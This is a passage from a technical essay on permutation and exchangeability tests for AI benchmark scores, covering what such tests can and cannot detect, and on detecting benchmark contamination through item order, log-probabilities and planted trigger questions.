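Cryptography has a long-standing procedure of this kind. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018) sets out how laboratories should check the physical devices that supply randomness to cryptographic systems. A device's unpredictability is easier to estimate if its outputs are i.i.d., so a laboratory must test that assumption before using the simpler method.

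The laboratory collects at least a million outputs and shuffles them 10,000 times. It computes eleven statistics on each shuffle, including the largest cumulative deviation, the number and length of runs, and the size of the data after compression. Two of these compare each output with a later one, and the laboratory computes them for gaps of 1, 2, 8, 16 and 32 places, which makes 19 comparisons in all. If the original value of any statistic is among the few highest or lowest, the laboratory treats the device as not i.i.d.

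Because the test makes 19 comparisons, Sönmez Turan and colleagues set a strict nominal false-rejection rate of 0.001 for each one. The published cutoffs reject at 12 of the 10,001 possible ranks, so the actual rate is 0.0012. A perfect device therefore has at most about a 2.3% chance of failing at least one comparison. That chance would be 62% if the comparisons were independent and each used the 5% level.

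Detecting a weak correlation at a strict cutoff takes a lot of data. With a million outputs, a lag-1 correlation of 0.0033 gives an even chance of rejection at the 0.001 level. With 500 benchmark items, the correlation would have to be about 0.15. With the same 500 items, a single one-sided test for positive correlation at the 5% level would need about 0.07. A benchmark developer is therefore better off with one or two well-chosen statistics than with NIST's whole battery.

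The battery also works poorly on right-or-wrong scores. For most of its statistics, a laboratory must first group binary data into blocks of eight, which would turn 500 scores into 63 numbers. The correlation between neighbours would then compare each block with the next, so it could miss a link between two adjacent questions.

Sönmez Turan and colleagues require more evidence than a pass. The company submitting the device must also argue from its design that the outputs are i.i.d. The laboratory must restart the device 1,000 times, collect 1,000 outputs after each restart, and run the tests on those data. This can reveal a shared factor, because if each restart gave the device a different bias, the outputs joined end to end would form blocks with different averages. The equivalent for a benchmark is to rerun the items with other prompt templates, as recommended in the previous section.

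The procedure can also be too strict. Hill (2019), in *The IID Assumption and YOU!*, a presentation for the testing company UL, reports that almost all the devices evaluated are not i.i.d., and objects that the standard doesn't define how close to i.i.d. a device must be. Hill simulated a ring oscillator, a circuit whose irregular timing supplies the randomness, and ran the tests on 100 sets of a million outputs at each level of irregularity. The simulated circuit passed all the tests at the expected rates only when the irregularity reached about 64% of the oscillator's period, whereas in real designs it is typically between 0.01% and 5%. Hill suggests that regulators set a maximum tolerable departure from i.i.d. or drop the i.i.d. route. A p-value can't supply that maximum, because with enough data even a trivial departure produces a very small p-value.

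### Restricted permutations

Sometimes a developer already knows why a full shuffle would lead the test to reject exchangeability. In the previous section's file of five subjects listed from easiest to hardest, the test would detect differences in difficulty between subjects that don't make the error bar too short. The developer can instead use a restricted permutation, which shuffles scores only within each subject. This tests whether the scores are exchangeable within subjects but doesn't test for differences between them.

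Suppose the twelve scores come from two subjects with six questions each, 111110 and 010000. The first subject has one wrong answer and the second has one right answer. Each can go in six places, so shuffling within subjects gives 36 possible arrangements. Of these, 12 have four runs or fewer, so p rises from 0.067 to 0.33. The difference in accuracy between the two subjects accounts for most of the bunching.

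The proof still holds when items are shuffled only within fixed groups. If such a shuffle can turn one order into another, both are compared with the same set of orders. The original order is equally likely to be any member of that set, so its rank is still uniform.

Other restrictions can break the proof. A developer who worries about gradual drift might let each item move only a few places from where it started. Take three items with different scores, and allow only a swap of the first two, a swap of the last two or no change. The six possible orders then form a ring in which each order is one swap away from its two neighbours:

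abc – bac – bca – cba – cab – acb – abc

Suppose T alternates between 1 and 0 around the ring. An order with T = 1 has a higher T than both orders it can be compared with, so its p-value is 1/3. Three of the six orders have T = 1, so a p-value of 1/3 occurs half the time. Half the orders can have the highest T in their comparison sets because each order has a different set.

*Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which this failure does not fade as the data grow. Each of n observations has a position, and a permutation may not move any value further than a set distance. About 37% of the time, the positions are such that the only allowed changes are swaps between one central observation and one other. Every swap changes the statistic's sign, so in half of these cases the original order gives a more extreme statistic than all the alternatives, and p = 1/n. With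 100 observations, a p-value of 0.01 therefore appears about 18% of the time on exchangeable data.

Barber and Ramdas also give a repair, which is to apply two random permutations one after the other. If items may move up to 20 places, each permutation moves them at most 10. For exchangeable data, the original and final orders are then like two independent draws from the same halfway order. The resulting p-value is at most α with probability at most 2α, so a developer who wants a 5% error rate should reject only when p is 0.025 or less. Barber and Ramdas prove a similar bound for balanced permutations, which swap exactly half of a treated group with half of an untreated one, although very small p-values remain unreliable in that case.

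For most benchmarks it is simpler to divide the file into fixed blocks and shuffle within them. This also limits how far an item can move and keeps the ordinary guarantee, without the factor of two.

### The paired test between two models

AI evaluators already use a permutation test for a different purpose, which is to check whether one model beats another by more than chance. This paired permutation test leaves the items in place and randomly swaps the two models' results on each one.

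Suppose model A is right and model B wrong on eight items, B is right and A wrong on two, and the models have the same result on all the others. A therefore leads by six. Only the ten items where the models differ can change the gap, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to swap or keep the two models' results on those items. In 112 of these, one model leads by at least six, so p = 0.109.

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to rank language models on recent mathematics competitions. It compares each model with every other and counts how many are significantly better and how many significantly worse, which gives each model a range of possible ranks. GPT-5, for example, had the highest score on the 40 CMIMC problems, 90%, with a rank between 1 and 4. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, offers the same test and lists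 every pattern of swaps when there are twelve items or fewer.

The null hypothesis in both cases is that the two models' results are exchangeable on each item. This is a symmetry between models, not between items. Reordering the items, even to put all the related questions together, would leave the p-value unchanged, because the total gap between the models doesn't depend on item order. The paired test therefore can't show whether the items are independent.

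The test assumes a kind of independence, because swapping the results separately on each item treats each item as separate evidence. Suppose the benchmark in the ten-item example had four more copies of every question, and each model answered every copy as it answered the original. The models would now differ on 50 items, with A ahead by 40 to 10, and the p-value would drop from 0.109 to about 0.00002 even though the copies add no new information. Swapping all five copies of a question together would return the p-value to 0.109. Questions that share a passage cause a milder version of the same problem. Repeated answers can cause it too. Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers per problem from each model and describe each pair in the test as a single answer from each.

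Chandrahas handles dependence with a separate function, which computes a confidence interval by resampling whole clusters. In the library's MMLU demonstration, Chandrahas compared nine models in all 36 pairs and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Scores on individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas gave each model an artificial list of 14,042 independent right and wrong answers that matched its published accuracy, then shuffled the model labels across the two lists in each pair. The resulting p-values depend only on how many questions each model got right, so they would be the same however strongly the real questions were related.

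## What can no exchangeability test detect?

A valid test of exchangeability rejects exchangeable scores at most 5% of the time, or whatever level the developer sets. Exchangeable scores can still depend on one another, so the test cannot detect this kind of dependence above that rate. This limit applies to every valid test, and we can prove it by counting the orderings of a single data set.

### The reordering argument

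The twelve scores from the previous section, six right and six wrong, have 924 possible arrangements.

1. Write each arrangement on a slip of paper, mix the slips and draw one. All 924 arrangements are equally likely, so a sequence produced in this way is exchangeable.
2. A valid 5% test must therefore reject such a sequence at most 5% of the time.
3. Since 5% of 924 is 46.2, the test can reject at most 46 of the arrangements. The other 878 or more always pass.
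4. The same reasoning works for any collection of scores, of any length. A 5% test can reject at most 5% of its arrangements.
5. Now take any source of exchangeable scores, however strongly they depend on one another. Whichever values it produces, their order is a random shuffle, so the test rejects with probability at most 5%.

A 5% test therefore has at most 5% power against scores that are exchangeable but dependent. Adding items doesn't raise this limit, because step 4 holds for any number of items, whether 12 or five million.

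Step 5 also follows directly from the definition of a valid test, because dependent but exchangeable scores satisfy the hypothesis being tested. Step 3 adds a separate limit for each data set. Using a different statistic can change which arrangements the test rejects, but the test can't reject more than 46. The tests in the previous section based on runs, cumulative deviation and blocks rejected 12, 24 and 36 arrangements, respectively.

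Replacing shuffling with another exact method would not help either. Roach and Valdar (2018), in *Permutation Tests of Non-Exchangeable Null Models*, define a permutation test at the 5% level as one whose rejection rate, averaged over all reorderings of any data set, is 5%. They cite Henry Scheffé's 1943 proof that, for a large class of problems, every test with an error rate of exactly 5% has this property.

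### Shared factors and shuffled files

In the earlier example, a developer tosses a coin to choose one of two prompt templates for the whole benchmark. The scores are exchangeable, so an exchangeability test at the 5% level rejects at most 5% of the time. This is true even with 5,000 items, when the error bar is about a seventh of the correct length.

These scores are not i.i.d., so a test aimed directly at the i.i.d. assumption might seem to have a better chance. Vovk shows that it doesn't. Suppose a test wrongly rejects i.i.d. scores at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's accuracy. With template A the scores are i.i.d. with an accuracy of 74.6%, so the test rejects at most 5% of the time. The same is true of template B and 65.4%. The coin toss averages the two rates:

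½ × 5% + ½ × 5% = 5%.

This averaging works for every exchangeable sequence that could continue forever, by de Finetti's theorem. Vovk (2019) remarks in *Testing randomness* that the textbook procedures presented as tests of randomness, meaning i.i.d. data, actually test the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

Checking the scores as they come in doesn't help either. An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and the developer can check this measure at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) notes that, for a stream of right-or-wrong scores, any useful e-process against i.i.d. data is also one against exchangeability. Its limit on false alarms therefore also applies to scores with a shared factor, so it can't reliably detect that factor.

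Shared factors in real evaluations can shift scores by much more than the nine points between the two templates. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same civics questions under two protocols. The model scored 20.8% when they sent the bare question and their code searched the response for an option letter. It scored 93.9% when they instructed it to finish with its chosen letter in a marked box. A permutation test on the first run would compare its scores with reorderings of the same scores, which all average 20.8%, so the test could not detect the protocol's effect.

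The same factor can affect one model much more than another. Huang and colleagues found that a single placeholder character in a system prompt made the difference between scores of 58.2% and 83.9% for one model, because the model copied the letters in the example answer. Another model lost 17 questions out of 60,389 with the same prompt. A shared factor therefore may not cancel out when two models are compared under the same setup.

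Shuffling also hides ordinary clusters from the test. If the developer of the earlier benchmark of 100 reading passages shuffles the file and discards the old order and the passage labels, no valid test of the scores can detect the clusters more than 5% of the time.

### What a pass is worth

Kang and Seo (2026) conclude in *DOMIC* that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single data set, and that "non-rejection carries no positive content". Their paper presents a method for finding changes in how variables move together over time, and a remark in its supplement considers sources that always produce the same arrangement. A deterministic model run on a fixed benchmark file is such a source, and its scores aren't exchangeable. With six right and six wrong answers, there are 924 possible sources of this kind, and a 5% test misses at least 878 of them.

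This is too strong if the developer has one particular departure in mind. In the file described in the previous section, accuracy falls from 80% to 60% halfway through. The test based on the largest cumulative deviation would almost always reject there, so a pass is a good reason to doubt that such a drop occurred, though not to doubt the many other departures that the test would usually miss.

The test has no power to detect a shared factor, because it passes at least 95% of the time whether or not the factor exists. A developer who initially gave a shared factor a 50% probability should, after a pass, put that probability between 48.7% and 51.3%.

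### Testing independence when the order is random

According to *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025), a finite sequence is i.i.d. if and only if it is exchangeable and its configuration, the collection of values without their order, is also what i.i.d. draws would produce. A permutation test examines only the order. Even if the order is random, the collection of values might still reveal dependence.

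*Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables* (Hutter, 2022) studies this problem for well-shuffled data whose values are only labels, so two values can be the same or different but not similar. The only evidence left is how many values appear once, how many appear twice, and so on.

If all the values are different and the population could be infinite, no valid test of this kind can reject the i.i.d. assumption. For example, a test that rejects whenever 500 questions are all different is invalid. Someone who drew 500 questions independently from a bank of a billion would get a repeat only about once in 8,000 attempts, so the test would reject nearly all of these i.i.d. samples.

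The conclusion changes if we know that the population is small. If we draw 26 cards from a shuffled deck of 52 without putting any back, they will all be different. Hutter notes that if the draws were i.i.d., with each card replaced before the next draw, the chance of seeing no repeat would be less than 0.2% (more exactly, about 0.05%). We can therefore tell that the draws are not independent, but only because we know the deck has 52 different cards. If we saw 26 different labels from an unknown source, we could not tell whether the draws were independent.

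A benchmark developer who takes 500 different questions from a known bank of 2,000 is in the same position as the card player. 500 independent draws would avoid a repeat less than once in 10²⁹ attempts, so we can be sure that the developer drew without replacement. But this kind of dependence makes the usual error bar too long, as in the earlier example of the same bank. Rejecting the i.i.d. assumption does not tell us whether the error bar is too long or too short.

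Repeats can provide evidence even when the population is unknown. Suppose every value in a shuffled data set appears exactly twice. Independent draws could produce some pairs, but they should also produce values that appear once or three times. Hutter makes this precise by treating the number of appearances of each value as a Poisson variable, a standard approximation for counts of rare events. If a value should appear λ times on average, it appears exactly twice with probability

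λ²e^(−λ)/2 = λ × (λe^(−λ)/2).

The bracket is largest at λ = 1, where it equals 1/(2e), or 0.184. The λs of all the values sum to n, the size of the data set, so the expected number of exact pairs is at most 0.184n. For 500 items that is at most 92 pairs, but a fully duplicated set has 250. Hutter simulated 10,000 duplicated data sets, and the best tests rejected more than 99% of them at the 5% level.

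Hutter also simulated draws from several decks, using tests that were not given the number of different cards. With two decks, 52 of the 104 cards were not enough to reveal the dependence, but 65 were. With six decks, it took 240 of the 312 cards. If a benchmark uses a small part of a large item bank, counting repeats will rarely reveal whether the developer drew items with or without replacement.

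### Duplicated benchmark items

Real benchmarks contain repeated questions, but not usually in such a regular pattern. Huang and colleagues checked TMMLU+, a set of exam questions in Traditional Chinese, and found 821 groups of duplicates covering 1,720 of its 23,072 rows. At most 820 of these groups can contain exactly two rows. This is below Hutter's limit of about 4,240 pairs for a data set of this size, so the number of pairs is no evidence against independent draws.

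The duplicates would have little effect on the error bar. If every group larger than a pair is a triple, there are 743 pairs and 78 triples. If a model also gives all copies of a question the same answer and items are otherwise independent, the standard error would be about 4% larger than the usual formula gives.

Hutter's tests rely entirely on duplicates, so they can't detect anything in a benchmark whose duplicates have been removed. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark from 11,621 national exam papers. They merged 265,736 reprinted questions with earlier versions and, after further filtering, published 255,854 questions. No two published questions should match, so a test based on repeats can't reject the i.i.d. assumption. But the questions came from whole exam papers, an average of 22 from each, and questions from the same paper may have related scores.

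Near-duplicates are even harder to detect. Suppose that 40 of the 200 prompts in a safety evaluation are light rewordings of the other 160. A test that counts exact repeats would treat all 200 as different. Hutter simulated this by copying every item and altering each copy so that it no longer matched its original. None of the tests detected the copying.

Hutter suggests grouping similar items and counting each group as one value. The outcome then depends on how similar two items must be to count as the same. A resized photograph is probably the same image, but an article that quotes another at length is a less clear case. Hutter's impossibility result covers only tests that treat items as bare labels, so someone who reads the questions can still notice that five are about the same passage.

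Duplicates can also spoil a benchmark while leaving its scores exchangeable. In another of Hutter's examples, a data set holds three copies of every item, and a developer sets aside a random 10% for testing. About 99% of the test items then have a copy in the training data, so a model that only memorises would get nearly all of them right. If it gets every item right, all reorderings of its scores are identical, and any permutation test gives p = 1.

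### What the number of right answers can show

When items are scored right or wrong, shuffling a 500-item run preserves only the totals, such as 350 right and 150 wrong.

The total number of correct answers can't reveal a shared factor, because a single i.i.d. source could explain any total. For example, 350 is the most likely total for a model with 70% accuracy. In the template example, the model gets about 373 right with template A and about 327 with template B, and neither total shows how it would have done with the other template. Either total looks like that of a model with a fixed accuracy and independent items, which is a correct description once the coin flip has picked the template.

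A total can occasionally reveal that a developer balanced a benchmark by design. In an earlier example, the developer chose 500 questions so that a deterministic reference model got exactly 250 right. A developer could decide in advance to reject the i.i.d. assumption if the total is exactly 250. This rule would wrongly reject i.i.d. scores at most 3.6% of the time and would always detect the balanced benchmark. But the balanced benchmark's fault is again that its error bar is too long.

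The developer must choose the suspicious total in advance, because every particular total is improbable. Even at an accuracy of 70%, the chance of exactly 350 right answers is 3.9%. Hutter gives the example of a million coin tosses with 314,159 heads. No coin produces exactly that number with a probability above 0.086%. The digits are the first six of π, but few people would have named that total before the tosses.

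Vovk's bound implies that, for 500 right-or-wrong scores, no event is more than 28 times as probable under an exchangeable distribution as under the i.i.d. distribution that makes it most probable. A test that wrongly rejects i.i.d. scores at most 0.1% of the time therefore rejects scores from any exchangeable source at most 2.8% of the time. The bound doesn't constrain a 5% test, because 28 times 5% is more than 100%, but the 5% limit for shared factors still applies.

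A run in which the answers are all wrong or all right has only one arrangement. A later section covers red-team tests that record no successes.

### What restores the missing information

The simplest remedy is to keep the original order, if it reflects how the items were collected. Vovk tested a well-known collection of handwritten digits in its original order. He gave each image a strangeness score, the distance to the nearest image of the same digit divided by the distance to the nearest image of a different digit. A test of whether neighbouring images had similar scores gave p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. If Vovk had shuffled the images first, a p-value that small would have been almost impossible. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) gives a test for ordered data that is guaranteed to be consistent against a broad class of departures from exchangeability, which means that its power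 approaches 100% as the data accumulate.

Group labels provide some of the same information as the original question order, and shuffling doesn't remove them. If the developer has recorded which passage each question belongs to, a test can compare scores from the same passage with scores from different passages, whatever order the questions are in. A later section covers the power of such a test.

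A second set of items can reveal a factor common to the whole first set, such as the author's taste for trick questions. The developer collects questions from another author, runs the model on both sets and repeatedly shuffles the authors' names across the scores. If the real gap between the two averages is larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps, the two authors' questions differ in difficulty for that model. Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) prove in *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* that, for several kinds of data, a well-chosen permutation test comparing two independent samples can detect differences as small as any valid test could, up to a constant factor.

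For prompt templates, the developer may not need more model calls. The developer can assign 250 of the 500 items at random to template A and the rest to template B, instead of tossing one coin for the whole benchmark. The expected gap is 9.2 points, and a 5% test that shuffles the template labels would detect it about 60% of the time. With 500 different items for each template, the power rises to about 89%. Running the same items with both templates is usually better, because the paired test from the previous section removes differences in difficulty between items. A significant gap would show that the wording matters, but two templates are too few to estimate how much scores vary across all the wordings a user might choose.

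## What does the order of a benchmark's items reveal about sorting and contamination?

Many benchmark files are sorted by subject, difficulty or source. As an earlier section showed, a permutation test on the scores will often reject exchangeability for such a file, although sorting doesn't change the full score or its standard error.

### Running only the first items

The order matters when someone runs only the beginning of the file to save time. In the earlier example of 500 questions, the file runs from the easiest of five subjects to the hardest, and the model's accuracy drops ten points with each subject, from 90% to 50%. On the first 100 questions the model scores about 90%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of ±5.9 points. On the first 200 it scores about 85%, with an interval of ±4.9 points. Neither interval comes close to the full score of 70%. A partial run can also distort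 comparisons between models. A second model that gets 70% in every subject would tie with the first on the full benchmark but trail it by 20 points on the first 100 questions.

Evaluation software makes this mistake easy. Inspect is an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its command reference, UK AISI's *inspect eval*, describes a limit option that accepts values such as 10 or 10-20, and its data-loading reference, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*, lists shuffling as off by default. In an official example, UK AISI runs the HellaSwag benchmark with a limit of 50 "for development purposes". That is sensible, because checking that code works doesn't require a representative score, but reporting the score as a benchmark result would be a problem.

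Shuffling the file with a recorded seed before taking the first 100 items fixes this problem. On the five-subject benchmark, the model would average 70% on such subsets, and 95% of them would give a score within about eight points of the full score. An order test on an older model's full run could show whether the first few hundred items resemble the rest, but shuffling takes almost no effort and works for any file.

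### Using order to detect contamination

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses a permutation test to look for contamination, which is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies, in a model's training data. The test uses the probability that the model assigns to the benchmark's text, not whether the model answers correctly.

A language model gives each token, a word or part of a word, a probability based on the text before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. Oren and colleagues join the benchmark's items into one text and compute its log-probability in the published order and in many shuffled orders. A model that trained on the benchmark file may have memorised the order of the questions, and it will then give the published order a higher probability than nearly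 all the shuffled ones.

The null hypothesis is that the items are exchangeable, as they would be if the benchmark's creators had shuffled the file, and that the model is independent of the file because nobody trained it on those items. If both are true, the published order is no different from another random shuffle, so the permutation p-value described earlier applies, with the log-probability as T.

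This plain test is expensive, because every shuffle means running the model over the whole file again, and with 100 shuffles p can't fall below 1/101. The published order also has to beat nearly all the shuffled ones, which is difficult if the model prefers some orders for other reasons. It may, for instance, give a higher probability to orders that put duplicate questions side by side. Oren and colleagues therefore devised a second version, the sharded test:

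1. Cut the file into contiguous pieces, called shards.
2. For each shard, compute the log-probability in the published order and subtract the average log-probability over many shuffles of that shard.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average of these differences is above zero.

Suppose 50 shards have an average difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The t-statistic is 0.5 / (1/√50) = 3.54, and p is just under 0.0005. The plain test would need about 2,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. However, the sharded p-value is only approximately valid, and its proof assumes i.i.d. items, whereas the plain test needs only exchangeable ones.

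### How many copies the test needs

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They planted ten test sets of 500 to about 1,500 items each in the training data and repeated each set between 1 and 100 times. Before planting each set, they shuffled it randomly to make its items exchangeable.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-values, plain test | p-values, sharded test |
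|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.099 to 0.544 | 0.156 to 0.478 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three MMLU subjects | 0.009 | Too small for the software to distinguish from zero |

The repeated 0.009 is the lowest p-value possible with 100 shuffles, 0.0099 truncated to three decimals. Reaching 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with the plain test would take tens of billions of shuffles.

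In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the sharded test could not reliably detect a single copy. It detected some of the test sets at two and four copies, and Oren and colleagues estimate the detection threshold at around four. They expect the test to do better on larger models, which memorise more.

Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks. Outside MMLU, the only p-value below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. A Bonferroni correction for all 31 tests would raise it to about 0.03, and they treat it as borderline. Based on the planted test sets, they think it unlikely that these models trained on most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times.

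### Two explanations for a rejection

The tests in earlier sections checked whether items were exchangeable. Oren and colleagues assume that they are, and test whether the model trained on the file. In a file that groups questions by topic, each question helps to predict the next, so even a model that never trained on the file can give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A rejection in their test therefore means either that the model memorised the order or that the file was never shuffled.

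| Were the items in the training data? | Published file in random order | Published file grouped or sorted |
|---|---|---|
| No | Rejects at most 5% of the time | May reject, because neighbouring items help to predict each other |
| Yes, in the published order | Rejects if the model memorised enough of the order | May reject for either reason |
| Yes, in an unrelated random order | Rejects at most 5% of the time | May reject, because neighbouring items help to predict each other |

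The bottom row shows that a model could have memorised every answer and still pass. This can happen when the published file is randomly ordered and the model trained on the items in an unrelated order, because any order it memorised then has no connection to the published one.

To separate the two explanations for a rejection, Oren and colleagues used negative controls, models that can't have trained on the benchmark. One was BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. For MMLU they also used GPT-2, which is older than the benchmark. The test rejected exchangeability for at least one of these models on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files. Neither model could have memorised the order, so Oren and colleagues suspect that the items in at least 14 of the files are not exchangeable.

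Chance could explain some of these rejections. If the cutoff was 5%, tests with two control models would reject at most about six of 57 properly shuffled files, on average. Fourteen is well above that, so several of the files probably have a systematic order.

Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files and combined the p-values from the other 43, which gave 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.011 for Mistral-7B and 0.362 for Pythia-1.4B. They call this heuristic evidence of mild contamination, because the filtering removes the test's guarantee. A topical order may also help a stronger model more than it helped the two controls, so some of the remaining files could still cause false alarms.

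Without a negative control, results from this test are hard to interpret. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied it to multilingual benchmarks and flagged several as contaminated, including PAWS-X, XCOPA and XQuAD. In *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) ran the sharded version on seven models and seven multilingual benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 pairs. They conclude that almost all the models show signs of contamination with almost all the benchmarks, but they don't report a negative control or a check that the files were in random order. XQuAD groups its questions by paragraph, which could produce a rejection even for a model that never trained on it. Unshuffled files might account for many of the 45 results.

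Oren and colleagues urge benchmark creators to shuffle their files and to say they did. Shuffling also hides clusters, as the previous section showed. Creators can shuffle without losing track of the clusters by publishing a separate record of each item's passage, author and original position with the shuffled file.

### Order tests with a known shuffle

Exchangeability is a much safer assumption when someone has documented the shuffle. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a documented shuffle to test whether one language model derives from another. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and models remember examples from late in training better than early ones. A developer who recorded the training order can therefore compute a suspect model's log-probability for each training example and correlate these values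 with the examples' positions in training. If the suspect model has no connection to the training run, any correlation is due to chance, because the order was random.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The method shows where a model came from but not whether a benchmark leaked.

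Another approach uses the order of the answer options within a single question. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) treats a question as leaked if the model gives the original order the highest log-probability. Ten options have 3,628,800 orders, so *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) shows the model only two options at a time, which leaves 90 ordered pairs to compare.

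These methods can detect questions that leaked individually, which a test based on the file's order cannot do. But each question provides little evidence. Even if the options are in random order, the original order of four options will score highest by chance for about 42 of every 1,000 questions the model never trained on. If question writers list numbers from smallest to largest or put "none of the above" last, a model may prefer the original order for that reason alone, which would make false alarms more frequent.

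### Models that hide their log-probabilities

Testers often can't run these methods on commercial models. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to a post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

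*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by building randomness into the benchmark before its release. The benchmark's creators add questions that contain one of several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!". For each trigger, they randomly choose one answer option and label all of its questions with that option, whether or not it is correct. A model that trains on the file tends to learn which answer goes with each trigger, while a model that did not train on it can match those answers only by luck, and its number of matches follows a binomial distribution.

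With ten options and eight triggers, the chance that such a model matches at least seven targets is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷.

When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four matched all eight targets and the fifth matched seven. Before fine-tuning, none had matched more than one. The calculation needs no assumption about the order of the file, because the creators drew the targets at random. The method works only for benchmarks that include triggers from the start, and it would miss a leaked paraphrase that drops the trigger phrases.

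### Paraphrased leaks and the power to find them

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that the test by Oren and colleagues can detect a leak only if the file leaked as a whole. It misses items that leaked as paraphrases, in another format or one at a time. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) makes a similar objection, calling the assumption that the published order leaked "a presumption that can often be violated".

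Paraphrased leaks appear to be common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a benchmark item in different words. They examined 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, and found duplicates for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, another programming benchmark. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, because most filters look for matching strings of text.

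Other detection methods compare benchmark items with reference items that the model is known not to have trained on. For example, they might test whether the model assigns unusually high log-probabilities to the benchmark items as a group. These methods don't rely on file order, but they assume that the benchmark and reference items would be exchangeable with each other if there were no contamination.

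In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three recent methods on 25 models and got the correct answer in only 201 of 335 cases. One method gave false positives when the reference items differed in style or content from the benchmark. The second generates its own reference items, but benchmarks were too small to give it enough data. The third gave similarly high scores to data the model had trained on and closely matched data it hadn't. They conclude that such tests can't yet replace published records of training data.

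A negative result also means little unless we know the test's power. In Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, power depends on three quantities. Write α for the fraction of items that leaked, m for the number of items, and e for the gap between the average detector values of leaked and clean items, in standard deviations. A leak shifts the benchmark's average detector value by α × e × √m standard errors. For 80% power at the 5% level, the shift has to be about 2.49, so

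smallest detectable α ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m).

With 500 items and a gap of half a standard deviation, the audit reaches 80% power only if at least 22% of the items leaked. With 5,000 items and the same gap, that threshold falls to 7%.

Even these figures may be optimistic. Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the number of items for nine audits. The predicted power was 80% for each, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, but the planned audits were often small. Simulating the planned test on items known to be clean or leaked gave more reliable sample sizes.

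The signal also fades as the leaked text becomes less like the original. Shihab and colleagues gave a small Pythia model extra training on question-answering items, with four copies of each. On a standardised scale, the gap between leaked and withheld items was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words reordered. When the training data contained only answers and their explanations, the gap was indistinguishable from zero.

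Braun looked for a stronger signal in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an item. The tests included models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. One result initially had p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the error in a correction the test used. Neither duplication level Braun tested gave a significant result.

### Leaks in the scores themselves

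Most benchmark developers have only the right-or-wrong scores, so they can detect a leak only if it visibly affects those scores. Suppose a model answers 60% of unfamiliar questions correctly but 90% of the questions that leaked into its training data. If 250 of the 500 items leaked, its expected score is 75%.

If the leaked items are the first 250 in the file, by the halfway point the model will have about 37 more right answers than an even spread would give. In shuffled files the largest gap exceeds 13 only about 5% of the time, so a test based on the largest cumulative deviation will almost certainly reject exchangeability. A shorter leaked block is much harder to detect: if only the first 20 items leaked, the lead would be about six right answers, and the test would usually miss it. Even a clear lead doesn't prove contamination, because the file might begin with an easier subject. If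 an older model that can't have trained on the benchmark shows the same lead, the early questions are probably easier.

Suppose the 250 leaked items are a random half of the benchmark. Each position in the file is equally likely to hold a leaked item, so the scores are exchangeable. By the argument in the previous section, a valid 5% test of their order rejects exchangeability at most 5% of the time. The same is true if the whole benchmark leaked and the file was in random order.

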